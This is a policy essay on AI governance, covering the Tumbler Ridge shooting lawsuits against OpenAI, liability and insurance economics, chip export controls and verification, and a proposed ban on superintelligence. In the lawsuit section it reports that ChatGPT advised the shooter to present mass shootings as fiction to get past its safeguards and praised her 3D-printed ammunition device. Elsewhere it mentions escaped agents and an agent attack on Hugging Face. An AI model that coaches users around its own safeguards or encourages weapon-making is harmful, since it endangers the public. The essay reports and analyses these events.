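On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, face 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The first seven came in April from families of people killed or injured. They called the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices" (CBS News, *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*). Another 30 followed in September from people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those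 suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), and the local school district is suing too.

The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account in 2025 thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. The September complaints also allege that the company's public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

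Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only after Van Rootselaar was publicly named as the killer. O'Leary also wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible and would report the banned account if it found it today.

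That last admission may matter a good deal, because O'Leary says OpenAI made some of the changes "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. If so, a court might ask why OpenAI did not recheck the accounts it had already banned under the old criteria.

In November OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all the suits, arguing mainly that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. In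 a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies any duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI also prefers to fight the case in Canada. In September it argued that British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge questions of local policing, mental health care and gun law (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also had a financial reason to oppose a move to Canada, because British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

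Corley has not yet ruled on dismissal, but on 3 December refused to keep the chat logs secret, with narrow exceptions such as advice on making weapons. Mother Jones had already reported from the logs that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to describe mass shootings as fictional to get round its safeguards, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In a filing made public on 7 December, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

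Those 1,800 refusals help both sides. They suggest that the model's training often worked, but they also gave the company many chances to notice the user.

If the judge lets the suits continue, the plaintiffs will still have to prove causation. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. OpenAI also says that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she said she disliked a newer version and would use other AI tools.

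### How the threat of paying prevents harm

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it averts. Economists and some judges write the test like this:

**take the precaution if its cost < probability of the harm it prevents × size of that harm**

Suppose a second team could recheck the most worrying accounts for $2 million a year and remove a 5% yearly chance of $100 million in harm. The expected saving is $5 million a year, so a company that pays for all such harm would hire the team. If the team cost $8 million a year, the company would not hire it, and on these numbers that would be the right decision.

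Most of the Tumbler Ridge claims are for negligence. To win, a plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the failure caused their injury. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if its product did harm.

Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm, and the company pays however careful it was. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from blasting and another whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand. American courts apply the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks for others even when people take care. Weil, who has done more than most to develop this approach to AI, wants courts to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

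At first sight the two rules should have the same effect, since a company facing either one would hire the team that costs $2 million and reject the one that costs $8 million. The difference that Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drew out concerns how much of a risky activity people do. Imagine a company that has already taken every worthwhile precaution, and for which each further million users brings $2 million in profit and $3 million in expected harm to others. Under negligence the company keeps growing, because it has been careful and pays for none of that harm. Under strict liability it stops. (It might stop too soon, since the users may gain much more from the product than the company earns from them.)

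Negligence also requires a court to name the precaution the company should have taken. This is simple in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI could have called the police, but it is much harder when a model behaves in a way nobody knows how to prevent. A developer could follow the industry's best practices, do great harm because those practices were poor, and owe nothing. This is probably the best reason for strict liability when AI systems act against their developers' intentions.

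The case for strict liability is weaker when users commit the crimes. It could make a chatbot company liable for every crime in which its product played some part, even if the chatbot refused to help. Courts may also find the comparison with dynamite more convincing for an escaped agent than for a conversation, because training a frontier model is uncommon while chatting with one is not.

### When to rely on lawsuits and when on rules

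In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) proposed choosing between liability and regulation by comparing them on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the company knows more than the regulator, because a company that expects to pay damages will act on what it knows, while a regulator can only write rules from outside. OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's conversations, its staff's assessments and years of similar cases, and no regulator had any of these. The advantage is less clear for a catastrophe. A developer knows its own model best, but governments know more about weapons and what hostile groups are trying to do, and no company can see the incidents its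 rivals keep private.

OpenAI could probably pay even very large damages in all 41 suits, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

A company may also never be sued, perhaps because victims don't learn what caused their injury. If only one victim in four wins damages, the company pays for a quarter of the harm and will turn down precautions that cost more than that. Harm from chatbots is fairly easy to trace because the logs record the user and the advice, although the company holds the logs and a family may not know to ask for them. But investigators might never discover which model somebody used to help design a virus, particularly if the attacker used a downloaded copy or several models. A disaster could also happen years after the mistake that caused it, or be so severe that courts stop working.

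Each lawsuit is expensive, but most of the cost arises only after someone has been harmed, whereas regulation costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong. For scattered injuries among a billion users, lawsuits may well be cheaper than having officials supervise every kind of conversation. For catastrophes, the cost of regulation is small compared with the losses it could prevent. A regulator with a budget of $100 million a year would save twice that in expected losses if it removed just a fifth of a risk with an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

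On these four points, liability is fairly well suited to chatbot injuries, and regulation to catastrophes. Shavell similarly thought the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

A company can be subject to both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither is enough alone, regulation because regulators don't know enough about the risk, and liability because companies may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A regulator can set a minimum that binds even a company that couldn't pay damages, and liability gives a better-informed company a reason to do more than the minimum.

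People who accept this still disagree about which should come first for frontier AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses what Weil considers the central problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. Weil describes the problem well, but whether liability can solve it for the largest harms depends mostly on Shavell's second point.

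### A company can lose only what it has

If a company has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the company is worth only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, and the rest of the damage falls on other people. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $10 million (1% of $1 billion), and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even on a $50 million safeguard that would eliminate the risk.

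| Company's worth | Most it expects to pay | Share of the $1 billion expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

Economists call a company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell covers in a survey of accident law. Switching from negligence to strict liability doesn't fix it, because a bankrupt company can't pay under either rule. Once the damage exceeds the company's worth, a disaster ten times larger costs the company nothing extra.

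The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay for a $100 billion disaster but not for the worst ones. A million deaths, valued at $10 million each (close to the figure American agencies use), come to $10 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $500 billion could pay at most $500 billion in damages, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, or 5% of the total. Its executives may have better reasons than money to prevent such a disaster, but those reasons don't come from liability law.

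### Punitive damages for smaller disasters

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked.

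An invented example shows how large such an award might be. Suppose careless containment gives a company a 5% chance each year of a recoverable incident, in which an escaped agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers. Suppose it also creates a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company feel all of it through the smaller incidents, a court would have to charge:

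**$100 million ÷ 5% = $2 billion per incident**

The company's expected costs then rise by $100 million a year, which gives it a reason to improve its containment. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of case where a court might consider such an award. A near miss that caused no damage would usually leave no one with grounds to sue.

The calculation depends on the chance of catastrophe, which no court knows. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $200 million, and two competent experts could easily differ by that factor of ten. Regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can set rules without putting an exact dollar figure on the risk.

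American constitutional law is another obstacle. The $2 billion in the example is 200 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten times or more will rarely be lawful. The Court has sometimes counted the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which would help justify a larger award, but courts would have to extend that idea a long way to cover a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

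Developers might also train their models to avoid the embarrassing behaviour that leads to lawsuits without fixing whatever might make a more capable model dangerous. Weil concedes this, and would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better containment would qualify because it would stop both the attack on the hospital and something worse, but a filter that only recognised hospitals would not.

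Weil's rule would also give companies another reason to hide incidents, since an honest report could become evidence in a $2 billion claim.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil observes that most objections come from people who doubt either that AI is dangerous or that the proposal is politically feasible. A simpler problem is that a company worth $1 billion cannot pay a $2 billion award, so punitive damages alone don't remove the limit on what a company can lose.

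### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes requiring developers to buy insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version in which the required amount would rise with the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models.

If the law made the company in the first example insure itself for $10 billion, an insurer would expect to pay out 1% of that, or $100 million, and would charge at least as much. The company would then have reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention, rather than $10 million, if the insurer lowered the premium for safer conduct. To do that, the insurer would have to inspect the company, much as an auditor does. An insurer that couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones would charge them all the same, and an insured company might then take less care than before.

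Car insurers can price a policy because they have records of millions of accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, so that one house burns down while thousands of others don't, but a flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of its customers on the same day.

So far the larger insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. These measures mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. In 2025, however, some insurers at Lloyd's of London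 began to offer a policy designed by a start-up, Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs badly.

Frontier AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new kinds of AI risk, enough to pay at most 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. One of the newspaper's sources said the coverage was much lower.

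If governments required much more coverage than insurers would sell, the requirement would effectively ban the most capable models. A legislature should decide openly whether to impose such a ban, rather than leave that decision to underwriters. A more workable rule would set the required coverage near what the market can supply and raise it as insurers gain experience. This would improve incentives to prevent mid-sized disasters, those causing hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars in damage, and leave the very largest to regulation.

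### Duties of care set by statute

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases may lose before any court decides whether OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI disputes that it owed them any duty. A brief statutory provision could settle whether developers owe such a duty. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the draft Senate bill contains a similar duty.

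Such a duty wouldn't help victims of a disaster if the damages were more than any developer could pay. It would also be vague until judges clarified it, one lawsuit at a time. Legislators could speed this up by listing practices that count as reasonable care, but if following the list also protected companies from lawsuits, companies would have little reason to do more.

The duty at issue in Tumbler Ridge, to report violent threats, is narrower. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting showed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report such threats. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) opposes that requirement and argues that companies should disclose more about how they handle these cases.

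A reporting duty risks producing too many reports, because a company is liable for the warnings it fails to give but not for needless ones. Suppose a report costs $500 in staff time and a missed killer costs $50 million in damages. Reporting a user then saves the company money whenever the chance that they will kill exceeds 1 in 100,000. For users just above that threshold, the police would receive nearly 100,000 reports about harmless people for each real attacker. Those harmless people would include novelists and teenagers in distress, and the teenagers might stop confiding in anyone or anything if a conversation could bring the police to their home.

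A legislature could avoid most of this by requiring a report only when a company's own trained reviewers judge a threat credible, and by protecting companies that honestly judge otherwise. The Tumbler Ridge suits would then depend on what OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025 and who, if anyone, overruled them. The court may soon have to examine those facts anyway.

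## Limits on chips and bans on more capable AI

No company could pay for the damage from the worst AI disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit can do little to prevent them. Some people therefore want governments to stop anyone from building the most dangerous models, either by restricting the chips needed for training or by banning the training itself. A ban works only if governments can catch those who break it, and chips are the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to monitor.

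### Why chips are a point of control

Developers train models with data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, points out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. A data centre with that many chips also uses enough electricity to attract notice. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people.

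Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect the global supply.

Counting chips also gives a rough idea of what their owner could train. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. With 50,000 of them, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about two months:

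**10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days**

Someone with 50 chips would need more than 150 years.

### American export controls

The United States has used this advantage against China since 2022. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips there. The rules still apply after the chips leave the United States, so a company in Singapore that buys them lawfully needs permission to pass them on to one in Shanghai. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American officials still allow Nvidia's H200 chips, which are a generation older than its Blackwell chips, into China case by case.

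Congress is close to tightening these rules. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill includes three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips as good as Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment.

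Attaching the measures to the defence bill improves their chances, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But the measures could still be dropped. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign last year, with White House support, that got a similar measure removed from the bill.

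### What is known about smuggling

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never publicly admitted this before, and Nvidia had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to check some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

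Huang (2026) said in a written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers, not where the chips went. A company that earns money on every chip has little reason to investigate a good customer. Huang also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked government and industry to work together.

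The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but gives no idea of how much. Even a small leak could matter. If smugglers diverted 5% of a million exported chips, the controls would look 95% effective, but the smugglers would still have the 50,000 chips in the example above. Scher and colleagues make the same point about any system for monitoring chips, that the danger comes from the absolute number that escape it and not from their share of the total. (The smuggled chips would be much less useful in small batches scattered across a country, since a large training run needs them closely connected.)

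Chinese developers can also rent American chips that stay outside China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Customs officers can't detect these rentals because no chip crosses a border, so the companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are.

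### Checking where a chip is

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way to verify that exported AI chips had not gone to a forbidden country. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, a trusted American company that controls the chips could vouch for them, or the chip could answer a signal, or ping, from a server in a known place.

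The ping works because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light and delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away.

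A smuggler could still copy the secret code that identifies the chip and have another machine in Singapore answer for it, or disconnect the chip. If the chip were disconnected, officials would at least know where to send an inspector. Huizenga's version allows the department to require a report whenever a check fails or someone appears to have tampered with a chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could do it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing. Still, Huang said in his statement that Nvidia already uses a system called Fleet Intelligence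 to help detect smuggling, which makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible.

Huizenga's version would not require the department to mandate kill switches in chips, and it excludes chips inside the United States. The department could also waive the rules if they overburdened American companies and other conditions were met. The checks would therefore help enforce export controls, but they would not show what American developers were doing with their own chips.

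### Whom export controls restrain

Export controls could make the world safer by keeping some groups from getting dangerous models, or by giving American developers a big enough lead to take more care. But a lead helps only if developers use it for safety, which the controls don't require. The controls also don't address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which ran at an American company that was entitled to its chips.

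The controls may also encourage racing. Scott told the hearing that losing the AI race was "not an option", and Huang's statement said that America "must win". Such statements give Chinese officials reason to hurry. Beijing had already denounced the chip measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A more practical objection is that China will respond by making better chips of its own. The United States would then lose sales and the ability to track what Chinese developers use. Huang argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, which would benefit Nvidia, but that doesn't make him wrong. The usual answer is to restrict chipmaking equipment as well, which slows the development of Chinese chips. This requires cooperation from the Netherlands and other countries whose companies would lose sales.

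Better training methods weaken limits on chips, just as they weaken the EU's compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could do with about 1,850 chips what took 50,000 three years earlier. Better methods weaken export controls less than they weaken a ban. American developers benefit from them too, so a shortage of chips can still keep Chinese developers behind. A ban is meant to keep everyone below some level of ability, and better methods make that level easier to reach each year.

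### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute says the prohibition should end only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence for the institute as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

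The unusual mix of signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety later put the total number of signatories at more than 50,000.

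Signatories described their demand differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter had proposed in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit the text, because nobody could build superintelligence under it today, but developers could get the prohibition lifted by persuading scientists and the public.

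The statement does not say who would decide whether its conditions had been met. A "broad" consensus could mean 70% of AI researchers or 95%, and a government could choose the experts to get the answer it wanted. The public might agree in one country and refuse in another. These details do not matter much in a petition, but a law or treaty would have to settle them.

The main argument for a prohibition is that nobody knows how to control such a system and a failure might be permanent. People who build AI take this risk seriously. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These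 opinions are weak evidence of the true probability, but in most industries a much smaller chance of far fewer deaths would stop a project.

Supporters also argue that people can have most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. A system that designs drugs, for example, does not need to outperform humans at politics or hacking. This is partly right, but today's general-purpose models are popular because one model can do many jobs, and developers may find it hard to improve a model's scientific ability without also improving many of its other abilities.

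Some opponents think AI itself could do the safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that systems capable enough to help may be too dangerous to trust. These are reasons not to rely on the plan, but they don't show that it would fail.

### Why careful developers race anyway

Many developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. A simple game shows why they may not. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how much each developer values each outcome.

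| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. They both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

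An agreement can change this if it comes with a penalty. A developer that breaks it by racing alone now expects 4 minus the penalty times the chance of detection. Holding back is the better choice when:

**4 − (chance of detection × penalty) < 3**

**chance of detection × penalty > 1**

With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection has to be above one half to deter racing. With a penalty of 10, it only has to be above one in ten, and with a penalty below 1, even certain detection would not be enough. A government that wants to stop racing can therefore raise the penalty or the chance of detection, but a severe penalty is useless if nobody can detect a violation.

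This is why a ban depends on verification. Detection can be imperfect, and several mediocre methods can add up. If satellite images and whistleblowers each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 51% chance, which is just enough for a penalty of 2.

The result also depends on what the players expect to gain. If a country values winning alone at 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed 7, which is impossible with a penalty of 2. But if its leaders think that winning means building a machine that nobody can control, racing alone may be worth less than 3 to them, and they would hold back without any threat as long as the other side did too. MIRI's hope for an agreement depends on leaders coming to believe this, and leaders who talk about AI as Scott does are far from believing it.

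### What an enforceable ban might look like

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model is among the most capable. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, and smaller systems such as those for self-driving cars would remain legal.

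Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, these checks would probably require physical access.

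Chip controls and an international agreement depend on each other. The United States can restrict exports on its own, but it can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's consent, and China would want to inspect American ones in return.

Counting chips cannot reveal better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a developer could match a model at the upper limit with fewer than 10²² operations, which the agreement would not monitor. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

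They therefore also want to ban some AI research, which is the most troubling part of the proposal. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. But a small team can test an idea on a few chips, and a government that supports the team would not want to catch it. Research is probably much harder to detect than a data centre, so the penalty would have to be much larger to make up for that.

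The agreement also gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of developing AI, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. METR's November review of Anthropic suggests that this problem may not be far off.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

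An agency that approves training runs and tracks researchers and every large group of chips would be powerful, even if its founders had good intentions. A government could use it to favour friendly companies or to watch its critics. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of the council in charge, so two countries could change the rules that everyone else has to follow.

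Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting the danger of abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries.

Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but the surveillance would be certain, while the dictatorship it is meant to prevent is speculative. This makes it much easier to justify inspecting giant data centres, which affects a few companies, than restricting what scientists may study. Export controls with location checks give governments even less power, particularly without a kill switch that would let one government turn off another country's hospitals.

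The lost benefits could be very large. Suppose superintelligence would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, and a ban delayed it by ten years. The delay would cost 100 million lives. Suppose also that scientists used the time to halve the risk of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than it cost if the original risk was above 2.5%:

**100 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 2.5%**

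If ten years of work removed only a tenth of the risk, the original risk would have to be above 12.5%. Counting future generations would lower both figures a great deal. People who agree that the risk is about 10% can therefore still disagree about a ban, because they disagree about how much the extra time would reduce that risk. A government that supports a halt should probably also spend heavily on safety research, or the delay may achieve little.

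Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would also give up America's lead in AI. A pause by the United States alone would not preserve that lead either. They think a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months.

### How far governments have gone

Respondents to the CFR survey thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, although Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect". But after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

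Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

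Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

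Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That oversight could become a form of verification, but Guterres can't make any country accept it.

None of these steps limits training, counts chips or punishes anyone, so they leave the incentives in the game almost unchanged. The incident channel may be the most useful, because governments used to sharing information about accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections later.

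In such a discussion, the United States could offer China the chips it wants in exchange for inspections. The AI Overwatch Act would make that offer harder to make for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act might help more, because it would give officials experience in locating chips, which a treaty could build on. But Huizenga's version leaves out every chip in the United States, and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty with that exclusion.

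## Strengthening society's own defences

A company can repair its software without waiting for the US and China to agree, and the repair protects against both countries' AI models. Measures like this build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or failure, whatever AI system caused it. A large public test of resilience came in October 2026, when PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, needed an emergency repair.

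### The emergency repair of PHP

PHP runs on a website's server and limits the memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete. An attacker who triggered this could run commands on the server without logging in. A second flaw let PHP keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request. The two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell.

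The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first flaw to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of it while fixing something else. At the time, nobody could find a way to exploit it. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team, which decided by consensus, stopped and restarted work for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

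AI-assisted audits proved that the problem was dangerous, and the foundation then made fixing it the top priority. The security firm Calif began one audit on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That claim leaves out the developer who had seen the first signs two years earlier.

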